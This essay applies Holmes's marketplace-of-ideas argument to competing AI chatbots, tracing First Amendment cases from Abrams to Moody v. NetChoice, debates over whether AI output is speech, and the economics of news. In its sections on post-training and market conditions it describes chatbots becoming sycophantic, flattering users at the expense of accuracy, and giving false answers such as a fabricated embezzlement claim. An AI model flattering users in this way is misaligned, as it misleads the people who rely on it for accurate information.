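# The Marketplace-of-Ideas Argument Applied to Competing AI Systems

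## What Holmes argued in Abrams and what the argument assumes

The marketplace-of-ideas argument is the claim that people are more likely to reach the truth when views compete openly than when officials choose among them. It comes from free speech theory, and its best-known statement is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s 1919 dissent in Abrams, a United States Supreme Court case about anarchist leaflets. Some people now apply the same reasoning to AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models. They argue that no official needs to decide what a chatbot should tell people about vaccines or taxes, because developers will compete for users and the better answers will win.

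"Better" here can mean more accurate or more balanced. Accuracy is how well a statement matches the facts, and balance is whether all the serious positions on a disputed question are presented fairly. A chatbot that discusses nuclear power only by listing true facts about accidents is accurate but unbalanced. Another might present the cases for and against nuclear power with equal care but get the Chernobyl death toll wrong.

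### The case

In the summer of 1918, while the United States was at war with Germany, President Woodrow Wilson sent troops to Russia, where the Bolsheviks had taken power the year before. Five Russian-born immigrants in New York objected. According to the majority opinion, abridged in Teaching American History's *Abrams v. United States*, the group printed five thousand leaflets using printing equipment that Jacob Abrams had bought on July 27 and installed in a basement. They distributed the leaflets around August 22, some by throwing them from a window. One leaflet, in English, called Wilson a coward. The other, in Yiddish, told munitions workers that their bullets would kill Russian revolutionaries as well as Germans and called for a general strike.

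Prosecutors charged the five defendants under the Espionage Act of 1917, which Congress had expanded in May 1918 to cover "disloyal" and abusive language about the American form of government. The first two of the four counts concerned such language. The third alleged that the defendants had encouraged resistance to the United States in the war, and the fourth that they had urged workers to cut the production of munitions. A jury convicted them. *Reading Holmes through the Lens of Schauer* (Blasi, 1997) reports that three defendants received twenty years in prison and another received fifteen. On November 10, 1919, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions on the third and fourth counts. Justice John Clarke wrote for the majority that a general strike in the munitions factories would hinder the war against Germany, whatever the defendants felt about Russia. Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis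 Brandeis joined him.

Much of the dissent concerns intent and danger. Holmes thought the defendants wanted to help Russia, not to hinder the war with Germany, and that nobody could see an immediate threat in "a silly leaflet by an unknown man." He called their politics a "creed of ignorance and immaturity." The passage that made the opinion famous comes in the last paragraph, and Holmes cited no precedent for it.

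### The passage, step by step

Holmes opened with the case for censorship. "Persecution for the expression of opinions seems to me perfectly logical," he wrote, as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*. He reasoned that people who are sure of their premises and their power, and who badly want a result, naturally write their wishes into law and sweep opposition away. Tolerance therefore needs explaining. Those who let opponents speak must think the speech powerless (Holmes's example is a man who says he has squared the circle), care little about the outcome, or doubt either their power or their premises.

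The argument depends on that last possibility. Holmes observed that "time has upset many fighting faiths," meaning that beliefs people were once ready to fight for have collapsed. He had made the point more bluntly the year before, writing that "certitude is not the test of certainty" in an essay reprinted as Teaching American History's *Natural Law*. This induction from history cannot show that any particular belief held today is false, but it does show that feeling sure is weak evidence of being right, and officials feel sure as often as anyone else.

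Holmes moved from doubt to freedom by arguing that people who have learned this lesson may come to believe, more firmly than they believe the foundations of their own conduct, that "free trade in ideas" is the better way to what they ultimately want. "The best test of truth," he wrote, is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market," and truth is the only ground on which people can safely carry out their wishes. Blasi takes this to mean that Holmes valued truth as a means of satisfying people's various desires. In Blasi's reading, "safely" refers to a political risk, that rulers may thwart those desires in the name of some truth that nobody was free to contest.

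General skepticism favors debate no more than it favors suppression, because if nobody can be certain, the public can't be certain either. *Speech, Truth, and Freedom* (Ten Cate, 2010) attributes this objection to the legal scholar Thomas Grey. To answer it, Holmes must also assume that ideas which survive open challenge are generally more reliable than ideas an authority selects. He offered little evidence for this assumption. He called the Constitution "an experiment, as all life is an experiment," and said the country had shown its repentance for the Sedition Act of 1798, an early law against criticizing the government, by repaying the fines.

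Holmes also allowed the government to punish speech that creates "a clear and imminent danger" of certain serious harms, because in an emergency it is too dangerous to leave "the correction of evil counsels to time." The usual explanation is that competition needs time to work. Blasi finds this too crude, since a refutation also has to reach the people whom the original speech persuaded, and whoever writes it may not know who they are.

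Holmes also said, in a limit that gets less attention, that he was speaking only of "expressions of opinion and exhortations," and only of cases "where private rights are not concerned." Blasi infers that the argument does not cover false statements of verifiable fact, such as those at issue in a libel suit. The philosopher Frederick Schauer, on whose work Blasi draws, thinks the market test is defensible, if at all, only for political and moral opinion. That restriction matters for AI systems because many of the questions people ask them are factual, and there are better ways to check a drug dosage, for example, than to see which answer is most popular. Citing Holmes to argue that competing chatbots will get facts right extends his argument to questions he set aside.

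In the opinion, Holmes wrote of a market and of free trade, but the phrase "marketplace of ideas" came later.

### Milton, Mill and the spring of 1919

The idea was old by 1919. In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton attacked the licensing of books and asked who had ever known Truth to lose to Falsehood "in a free and open encounter." The Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee used those lines as the epigraph to *Freedom of Speech* (1920), a book prompted by more than 1,900 wartime prosecutions and other proceedings over speeches and writings. Unlike Holmes, Milton was predicting which side would win.

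John Stuart Mill gave the fuller argument in *On Liberty* (1859), and Ten Cate sets out its four parts. Nobody is infallible, so a suppressed opinion may be true. An opinion that is mostly wrong may still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if the prevailing view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will not understand the grounds for it. Without vigorous debate, the view also loses its meaning for them and stops affecting how they live. The last two reasons hold even if the authorities are right, which makes Mill's case stronger than one that rests on fallibility alone.

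Holmes re-read *On Liberty* in early 1919, but it did not immediately change his view of free speech. That March he wrote for a unanimous Court in *Schenck v. United States*, upholding convictions for mailing drafted men a circular against conscription. A week later, again for a unanimous Court, he upheld the conviction of Eugene Debs, the country's leading socialist, for a speech. These opinions fit his record. Rabban (2020), in *Historical Perspectives On Holmes's Dissent In Abrams*, describes four decades in which Holmes mostly shared the hostility of American judges to free speech claims. In a 1907 contempt case, he had even written that punishment after publication "may extend as well to the true as to the false."

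By November Holmes had tightened the test. In *Schenck* he had required a "clear and present danger"; in *Abrams* he required the danger to be "imminent" and the harm to follow "forthwith." Holmes insisted that he had changed nothing, but Rabban shows in detail that his position had changed. The causes are harder to rank. The law professor Ernst Freund criticized the Debs decision in *The New Republic* in May (Holmes called the article "rather poor stuff"). Judge Learned Hand objected by letter. Chafee argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in June that "clear and present danger" ought to be a real limit, and in July the political theorist Harold Laski hosted Chafee and Holmes for tea. Laski had written that people find the means of truth "in the clash of ideas." The facts also differed, since the defendants in *Abrams* had attacked the intervention in Russia, not the war with Germany.

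### Does competition discover truth?

Readers still disagree about what Holmes meant by truth. Mill believed that there are objective truths and that societies accumulate them. Ten Cate argues that Holmes did not, and that "truth" in the dissent refers to whatever a majority or a dominant group ends up choosing. The 1918 essay gives this reading some support. Holmes recalled that when he was young he called truth "the majority vote of that nation that could lick all others," and he still thought the remark partly right. Yet in the same essay he treated agreement as evidence, which suggests he thought there was something to be wrong about. He wrote that if everyone else in the room sees the table, he can trust his eyes, but if he is alone in what he sees, "probably something is wrong with my works."

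Blasi offers a more modest reading, in which the market's merit is that it is "the most viable alternative to authoritative decree." He later complained in *Holmes and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2005) that the market metaphor had drawn too much attention to the search for truth and too little to free speech's role in controlling abuses of power.

The wording of the dissent favors the modest reading. "Better reached" and "best test" are comparisons, and the best available test can still be a poor one. The majority-vote reading, in which acceptance makes a thing true, is useless for arguing about AI systems because it makes the most popular chatbot accurate by definition, leaving nothing to find out.

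### Accuracy, balance and official error

People who invoke Holmes often treat three claims as one: that competition yields accuracy, that it yields balance, and that it guards against official error. His dissent best supports the third. Several independent sources of information may all be mistaken about something, but no official can impose the same mistake on all of them, and one of them can still correct it. Holmes cited the Sedition Act of 1798 as an example of official control. His support for the first claim is weaker. He held that competition tests ideas better than power does, which could be true even if many of the ideas that survive are inaccurate.

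Holmes said nothing about balance. The leaflets he defended were abuse from beginning to end, and he thought the defendants had as much right to publish them as the government had to publish the Constitution. He did not suggest that Abrams owed Wilson's side a hearing. A competition among ideas for acceptance is at least as likely to end with one winner as with every serious position fairly on view. Mill comes closer to asking for balance. He wrote that whoever "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and he wanted people to hear opposing views in their most persuasive form. But this was advice about how to think, and Mill did not predict that competition among publishers would supply such a hearing unprompted.

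### How a developer makes an AI system

Knowing where an AI system's answers come from helps show how these claims apply when the competitors are AI systems. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer, the company or group that trains or adapts the model and decides how it behaves, builds it in stages.

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next at each point in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the right continuation more probable. The model picks up facts, styles of argument and common errors this way. The developer chooses which text to collect, what to filter out, how heavily to weight each source and language, and when to stop collecting.

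A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions reliably. The developer supplies examples of good answers, has people or other models rate competing answers, and trains the model toward the ones that score well. During this stage, the developer's written guidelines and the raters' tastes shape much of the model's tone, its refusals and its handling of disputed questions. If raters favor answers that tell them they are right, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

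Many products add grounding. When a question arrives, the product runs a search or looks through a chosen set of documents, and the model bases its answer on the results. The developer decides when to search, which index to use and which sources to favor.

Suppose someone asks a model whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, a question on which economists disagree. Pretraining largely determines which studies the model can recall and which phrasing comes most readily. Post-training determines whether it gives an answer, describes the competing views or declines to take a side. Grounding may supply a think tank's report or a journal's review of the evidence. The model will handle the question in some way even if its developer never considered the minimum wage.

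### From speakers to systems

Abrams was one speaker among many. Everyone who picked up his leaflet read the same text, and anyone who disagreed could print a reply. A popular AI system answers millions of people, and a single change in post-training can shift its answers to all of them at once. Yet each answer goes to one person, and the next person may get different wording. Blasi's worry about refutation applies more strongly to AI systems than to leaflets, because a critic often cannot see the answers people received, let alone find the people who believed them.

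In Holmes's picture, thoughts compete and each listener judges them one at a time. An AI system has already sorted through many thoughts by the time the user reads its answer, so the competition is between systems, and users choose among them as whole products. Someone may pick a chatbot because it is cheap or good at writing code, and get its treatment of immigration along with the rest. Elections are flawed tests of opinion for the same reason. Ten Cate notes that many Americans voted for Ronald Reagan because they saw him as a leader, while disagreeing with much of what he proposed. A developer's market share is no better a measure of whether its system is right about any given question.

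### What the argument needs

For Holmes's reasoning to carry over, then, several things have to be true of the market for AI systems.

The argument assumes that new developers can enter the market. Abrams went from buying a press to scattering leaflets in under four weeks, working at night in a basement. If a better answer requires a newly pretrained model, and few organizations can pay for one, many ideas that might have won will never reach the market.

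The competing systems must also differ from one another, including in the mistakes they make. Five thousand copies of the same leaflet still express only one view. Developers who train on much the same text, or on one another's outputs, may produce systems that share errors. A user who checks one of these systems against another will then see them agree on those errors and be wrongly reassured.

The argument assumes that users prefer accuracy to agreement, or at least reward accuracy often enough that developers notice. Holmes was not hopeful about this. "Men to a great extent believe what they want to," he wrote in his 1918 essay "Natural Law." If users favor the chatbot that tells them they were right, competition will push developers toward flattery as effectively as it might have pushed them toward accuracy.

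Users also have to compare systems. A person who puts every question to the same system never sees how its rivals would answer, however many there are. Journalists and independent testers can do some of the comparing for others, but users must then hear about the results and be willing to switch.

Finally, the argument requires that government not decide which ideas win. Holmes had prison sentences in mind. But an official has fewer people to pressure when there are a handful of large AI developers instead of thousands of pamphleteers, and canceling a contract or withholding a license may work as well as prosecution.

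The three claims depend on these conditions to different degrees. Protection against official error requires a government that does not interfere and a few developers who differ from one another, and it can survive even if many users make little effort. Accuracy requires all five conditions, and balance requires something more, because users who care about accuracy and compare systems carefully may still be content with one that tells them nothing false but gives them only one side.

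## How American courts used the argument, and whether it covers AI output

Holmes's opinion in *Abrams* was a dissent, so it was not binding. Over the next fifty years the Supreme Court came to protect nearly all political advocacy, and several justices used his market argument to explain the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. They used it for different purposes, and in some of the most important opinions they did not claim that competition among ideas leads to the truth.

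### From dissent to doctrine

In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court upheld the conviction of Benjamin Gitlow, a socialist who had published a manifesto calling for mass strikes and a dictatorship of the proletariat. Holmes dissented, again with Brandeis, because he thought the manifesto had no chance of starting anything. He also wrote that if the "dominant forces of the community" were destined to accept proletarian dictatorship in the long run, free speech means only that such beliefs "should be given their chance and have their way," though he did not suggest that the winning belief would be right.

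Brandeis gave a different reason two years later. California had prosecuted Anita Whitney for helping to found a state branch of the Communist Labor Party, and the Court upheld her conviction in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Brandeis voted with the majority on a procedural ground, but his separate opinion, which Holmes joined, reads like a dissent. He agreed that free discussion helps people discover political truth, but he put more weight on self-government. He said the founders thought public discussion was a political duty and "an inert people" the greatest menace to freedom. When there is time to expose a falsehood, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence."

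Holmes wrote in *Abrams* that people need truth to act safely on their wishes. One excellent chatbot that everybody trusted might supply that truth. Brandeis would have had reason to worry about a public that took its opinions from the chatbot and stopped arguing, even if every answer was correct.

The phrase "market place of ideas" first appeared in the Court's opinions in 1953. A House committee investigating lobbyists had demanded that Edward Rumely, who ran a conservative publishing group, name the people who bought its books in bulk. He refused, and in *United States v. Rumely* the Court held that the House had never given the committee the power to demand the names. Justice William O. Douglas would have decided the case on First Amendment grounds. He wrote that Rumely's group "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas," and he feared that readers would avoid controversial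 books if the government could learn their names.

Justice William Brennan recognized that those readers had rights of their own in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened addressees, without relying on any right of the foreign senders. Brennan wrote in a concurrence that it would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers." Lawyers who want constitutional protection for AI output rely heavily on this reasoning because it protects a reader even when the writer has no rights.

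A stricter form of Holmes's position on dangerous speech prevailed in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, overruled *Whitney*, and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The unsigned opinion does not mention a market. Judges can accept the rule because they distrust officials, without believing that open debate tends to produce true conclusions.

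### False statements of fact

Holmes had limited his argument to opinions and exhortations, and for a long time the Court roughly kept to that limit. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the country relies on "the competition of other ideas" to correct a pernicious opinion. He added that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, though the Court protects some of them so that people will not be afraid to say true things.

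*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) extended the market reasoning to plain lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. Six justices voted to strike down the law, but for different reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, quoted Holmes and wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." He noted that people had already ridiculed Alvarez, and suggested that the government could post a list of medal winners online. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, gave such lies less protection but thought Congress could write a narrower law. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, replied that the Defense Department could list only certain top honors awarded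 since 2001. All three opinions left the government free to punish fraud, perjury and defamation.

Kennedy's remedy of counterspeech suited the facts in *Alvarez* unusually well because the lie was public, a record could refute it, and many people were angry enough to check it. A chatbot usually gives a false answer to one person, who asked because they did not know the answer and so may not recognize the error.

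People do sometimes catch false AI output. In 2023 a journalist using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, received a response claiming that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist established within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. Because the journalist had the habit of checking and a professional reason to do it, the episode is a weak guide to what most users do with a wrong answer.

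### One metaphor, two policies

The market argument, used so far to keep government out, can also support regulation, because governments routinely police real markets against fraud and cartels. In *The Worst Test of Truth*, Joo argues that lawyers who reason from free markets to free speech misdescribe both markets and how governments regulate them. American courts have also accepted that if ideas compete in a market, the government may have to stop sellers from rigging it.

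The best example is the antitrust case against the Associated Press, a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its bylaws stopped members from supplying news to outsiders and made it very hard for a member's local competitor to join. The federal government sued under the Sherman Act. Judge Learned Hand, who had written to Holmes about free speech before *Abrams*, ruled against the AP in 1943. He wrote that the First Amendment presupposes that right conclusions are more likely to come "out of a multitude of tongues, than through any kind of authoritative selection." He conceded that many people would always think this folly, "but we have staked upon it our all."

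The Supreme Court affirmed in 1945. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources," and that the Constitution guarantees freedom to publish, but "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not." Justice Frank Murphy objected that the government had never before used the Sherman Act to intervene in the spread of information. But the intervention was narrow, because the decree concerned who could get the news and gave officials no say in what the AP reported.

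In *Access to the Press* (1967), law professor Jerome Barron urged courts and legislatures to create a legal right of access to the mass media. He called the prevailing view of the First Amendment "romantic" because it assumed that the marketplace of ideas regulated itself. He argued that a few owners controlled the mass media, and that a right to speak meant little to someone whom every editor could turn away. The right he proposed would at least stop newspapers from arbitrarily refusing letters and political advertisements.

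Beginning in 1949, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforced the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing sides a fair hearing. Related rules gave people a chance to answer personal attacks. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused his demand for free time to reply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, announced on the same day as *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court backed Cook without dissent. Justice Byron White wrote that the First Amendment exists to preserve "an uninhibited marketplace of ideas in which truth will ultimately prevail," and that neither the government nor a private licensee may monopolize it. He put the rights of viewers and listeners first. His main premise was that the spectrum has room for only so many stations, so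 the government had to license some speakers and refuse others, and it could attach duties to the license.

The fairness doctrine required balance but did little for accuracy. A station could comply by giving equal time to two speakers who were both wrong. Justice White acknowledged that the rules might defeat their purpose by making stations avoid controversy altogether, and said the Court could reconsider if that happened. The FCC decided in the 1980s that it had happened, and stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987.

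The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida law required any paper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply, free and just as prominently. *The Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies. Barron argued Tornillo's case and lost unanimously. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion sets out the case for access at length, including the closing of rival papers and the enormous cost of starting one, and does not dispute it. Burger still held, without mentioning *Red Lion*, that the government may not tell editors what to print. He wrote that a responsible press is desirable but that the Constitution does not mandate one. He also expected that editors who had to print replies would write less about politics.

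These decisions are more consistent than their shared metaphor suggests. The Associated Press case let the government act against private agreements that kept competitors out. *Tornillo* barred it from dictating what a speaker says, while *Red Lion* allowed milder control of content where the government already licensed speakers. AI developers don't hold licenses to a scarce public spectrum. High costs may limit how many companies can build leading models, but Burger accepted that costs also limited the number of newspapers, and the Court still ruled against Tornillo. A rule requiring chatbots to give both sides therefore looks much harder to defend than an antitrust suit against their developers, at least if a court regards chatbot answers as the developer's speech.

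### *Moody* and the AI tool

The Court returned to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Texas law barred platforms from discriminating by viewpoint. Texas defended it as a way to correct the mix of speech on platforms that its officials thought were biased against conservatives. NetChoice, a trade group that includes large technology companies, challenged both laws.

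Justice Kagan's majority opinion treats a platform's curated feed as an expressive product, like a newspaper's opinion page. She wrote that it is no job for government "to decide what counts as the right balance ..." She said of the reply law in *Tornillo*, "However imperfect the private marketplace of ideas, here was a worse proposal." Like Holmes, she argued by comparison without claiming that the private market works well. In keeping with *Associated Press*, she also wrote that citizens need access to information from many sources and that government may protect that access by means such as enforcing competition laws.

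*Moody* decided less than these passages suggest. NetChoice had challenged every application of the laws at once, and the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined what else the laws covered. Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, reported that by June 2026 the Florida judge had refused to rule for either side without a trial. Kagan also wrote that the Court was not addressing "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online," without applying any editorial standards.

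Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" to remove hateful content and a large language model determines what counts as hateful. She did not answer the question. A platform that writes detailed rules and uses software to apply them has plainly made a choice, but owners who only ask a model to remove hateful content have left most of the decisions to it.

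Her question applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a model produces the words as well as sorting them. If a developer's guidelines call for presenting the main views on disputed economic questions, an evenhanded answer on the minimum wage reflects a human decision. But if the same answer misstates a study because the model learned a common error in pretraining, nobody at the company decided to say that.

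### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

One view is that a chatbot's answer is its developer's speech. On a Washington panel transcribed by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice pointed to the choices that go into a chatbot, from its training data to its sense of humor and how firmly it disputes a user's mistakes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar claim in a suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act" and argued that Colorado would therefore be forcing it to change its expression. According to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*, the two sides paused the suit while legislators worked on a replacement law, so the theory did not get a quick test in court.

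Megan Iorio, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took the narrower position on the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. That seems right. Deciding that a chatbot should argue with its users resembles editing more than deciding how many processors to train it on does, and a law may regulate only one of these decisions.

Developers sometimes argue that a chatbot's output is the user's speech, not theirs. In the *Walters* case, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" that helps users create their own content, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. This theory works well when someone has a chatbot polish a letter to a senator. The letter states the writer's views, and a state that banned the tool would burden the writer much as a tax on ink burdens a newspaper. The theory works badly when a user asks a question. The journalist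 who asked about Walters was not accusing anyone of embezzlement, so it is hard to treat the accusation in ChatGPT's answer as the journalist's speech.

Others argue that the output is nobody's speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, contends in a brief that a language model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It adds that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author. Character Technologies, a chatbot developer, replies that words are "pure speech" and a court need not look for an intended message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Earlier cases offer some support, since the Court has protected parades and abstract art that carry no clear message. But people organize parades and paint pictures, so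 those cases do not settle whether words that no person chose are protected.

If the theory that AI output is nobody's speech settles the matter, a state may forbid chatbots to explain the case against its new sales tax. This is close to what Holmes feared. Iorio, who does not think all output is speech, called official control over the viewpoints people see probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field.

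The fourth theory avoids this by starting with the listener's rights. On the panel, Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights, though Americans have a right to read him. *Lamont* also supports this approach. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that robots have no rights of their own and said the strongest interests belong to users, who seek information and help shape what they get back. This theory is the most natural basis for the marketplace-of-ideas argument, because Holmes and Mill cared about what audiences would come to believe.

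The argument from listeners' rights has two difficulties. First, AI output may lack a willing speaker, whereas Aristotle and the senders in *Lamont* were people or governments with something to say. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), a case on drug price advertising, the Court gave consumers a right to receive information but also said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." It is unsettled whether a developer that is willing to run a chatbot counts as a willing speaker of every sentence the chatbot generates. Second, listeners' rights can be used to justify regulation as well as to defeat a ban. In *Red Lion*, the Court put listeners first in order to uphold the fairness doctrine, and a state might argue that its citizens' right to receive information supports a rule requiring developers to publish their error rates.

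*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues for protection partly on the ground that treating AI output as speech leads to a better regime than letting government decide what answers AI may give. This is a persuasive reason to distrust censorship, but it does not show that the answers people get under the protected regime will be accurate. A court could protect chatbots' output without finding that any of them is reliable.

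### *Garcia* and the rulings since

A federal court first faced the question directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the developer and Google, alleging among other things that the product was defective. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, to dismiss the suit, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected just as video games and other expressive media are.

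On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage," as an Associated Press report on the site of the Free Speech Center quotes her. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech." The combination is odd, since it is hard to see how users have a First Amendment right to receive something that may not be speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), was baffled by her remark that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (LLM is short for large language model.)

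The oddity comes partly from the timing, because Conway was deciding whether the suit could continue before the parties had assembled evidence about how the developer trained the model or how much control it had over the answers. Barrett's question can't be answered without that evidence. But the delay harms defendants, who want to avoid a long and expensive case over protected expression. For that reason, FIRE, a free speech group, urged the courts to allow an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025).

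No appeals court decided the issue. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and midwesterncitizen reports in *When Chatbots Talk* that the settlement was part of a package covering similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. Other judges may consider Conway's order, but it does not bind them.

Later rulings have addressed related questions without settling this one. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. He reasoned that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the platform's speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that this reasoning protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to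 recommend one. If a court applied the mirror idea to chatbots, the output of a sycophantic chatbot that repeated each user's opinions would be harder to defend as its developer's speech than the output of one that followed a stated editorial policy. The idea may not carry over, however, because chatbots compose new text, whereas a feed mostly arranges what other people wrote.

In September another federal judge denied xAI's request to stop Minnesota from enforcing its ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualized images of people. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor because of the harm such images do. He also relied on the company's delay of almost three months before suing, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized. Neither ground has much bearing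 on a chatbot's answer to a factual or political question.

A suit over a shooting at Florida State University could produce a more direct answer. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and in October 2026 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported her filing against OpenAI's First Amendment defense. Even a ruling that chatbot answers are speech would not fully settle her claim, because the First Amendment has never protected all speech, and some speech that helps people commit crimes is unprotected. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July that courts had given no definitive guidance, and the August and September rulings did not provide it.

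### Schroeder's flow of information

Some scholars would rather change marketplace theory than look for a speaker behind AI output. Jared Schroeder, a media law scholar, proposed this in *Marketplace Theory in the Age of AI Communicators* (2018), when the AI speakers in the news were mostly automated social media accounts. Traditional marketplace theory assumes that humans reason their way toward truth by exchanging views. Schroeder would base the theory on the flow of information instead, so that the main question becomes whether people can get the information they need, whatever produced it.

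The Supreme Court had already moved partly in this direction in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), when it struck down a Massachusetts limit on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. It reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on the identity of its source. Schroeder's approach extends that reasoning, but *Bellotti* does not settle the matter for AI systems, because corporations act through people.

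The marketplace argument works well against a hypothetical ban on AI models discussing the sales tax. Such a ban would cut off information that voters could use, and a court could say so without first deciding whether a model has intentions or whether a developer approved the sentence. The argument also gives a reason to worry about private restrictions on information, as Justice Black did in the Associated Press case, as well as government censorship.

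Automated flooding is a harder case. If someone uses a language model to run fifty thousand accounts that all post the same false claim about the tax, more information circulates, but a voter has more trouble finding the actual rate. If the theory counts only volume, it protects the flood. If it counts variety or usefulness to the voter, someone has to decide which messages get in the way, and if a government official decides, the objection in *Tornillo* and *Moody* applies again. Limiting the number of fake accounts one person may run would raise fewer problems than limiting false claims, because officials could enforce the limit without judging what the accounts say. However, it would not help if a chatbot gave fifty thousand real people the same wrong answer.

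Information can flow freely through those private answers without facing any competition. If no user ever sees a rival answer about the tax, nothing has tested the information in the way Holmes had in mind. Schroeder's approach can explain why a court should protect a chatbot's answer when it has no human speaker. The claim that people will end up with the more accurate answer needs separate evidence about what suppliers of information produce when they compete and what their customers reward.

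## What the economics of news says about competition and truth

Newspapers and broadcasters competed to inform the public long before chatbots did, and economists have studied how that competition affected the accuracy of the news. Some of this research concerns outlets that want to mislead people. The rest concerns readers who would rather not hear certain things, which is a harder problem for the marketplace-of-ideas argument.

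### Goods and ideas

In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the University of Chicago economist Ronald Coase asked why people who distrust ordinary markets put so much trust in the market for ideas. He thought these attitudes contradicted each other. Educated people tend to assume that buyers of soap or housing are ignorant, sellers are unscrupulous and officials are competent. But when the product is an opinion, they assume that readers choose wisely, publishers serve the public and officials are dangerous.

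Coase's explanation was self-interest and self-esteem. Intellectuals make their living in the market for ideas, so they exaggerate its importance and don't want anyone to regulate it. He thought the press behaved the same way. American newspapers defended their own freedom fiercely but in forty-five years had raised few doubts about federal regulation of broadcasting. British newspapers supported the BBC's monopoly because commercial stations would have competed with them for advertising. They also did their best to limit the BBC's news broadcasts, which at first were not allowed before 7 p.m.

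Coase wanted economists to approach the markets for goods and ideas in the same way, even if they ended up recommending different policies. Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to ignorant consumers or to harms that fall on third parties. Both problems are at least as bad for ideas, since a pundit whose bad proposal becomes law does not compensate the people it hurts. Coase concluded that by these standards the case for government intervention is stronger for ideas than for goods. One can read this as an argument for regulating speech or as a reason to doubt the standards.

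The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro supply most of a good reply to Coase in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008). They point out that governments have an interest in manipulating the news. On most days the American government does not care what most newspapers print, but it has intervened in wartime and over scandals, when voters most needed accurate information. Officials who regulate soap seldom have this conflict of interest, because soap makers seldom say anything about them.

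*Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox, examines the claim that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech. Goldman and Cox object that even a perfectly competitive market supplies whatever buyers will pay for at the lowest cost, whether or not it is true. If people want horoscopes, an efficient market will provide them cheaply, and by economic standards nothing has gone wrong. Real markets are also imperfect. Joo notes that mail fraud and securities laws exist partly because markets are bad at identifying the truth.

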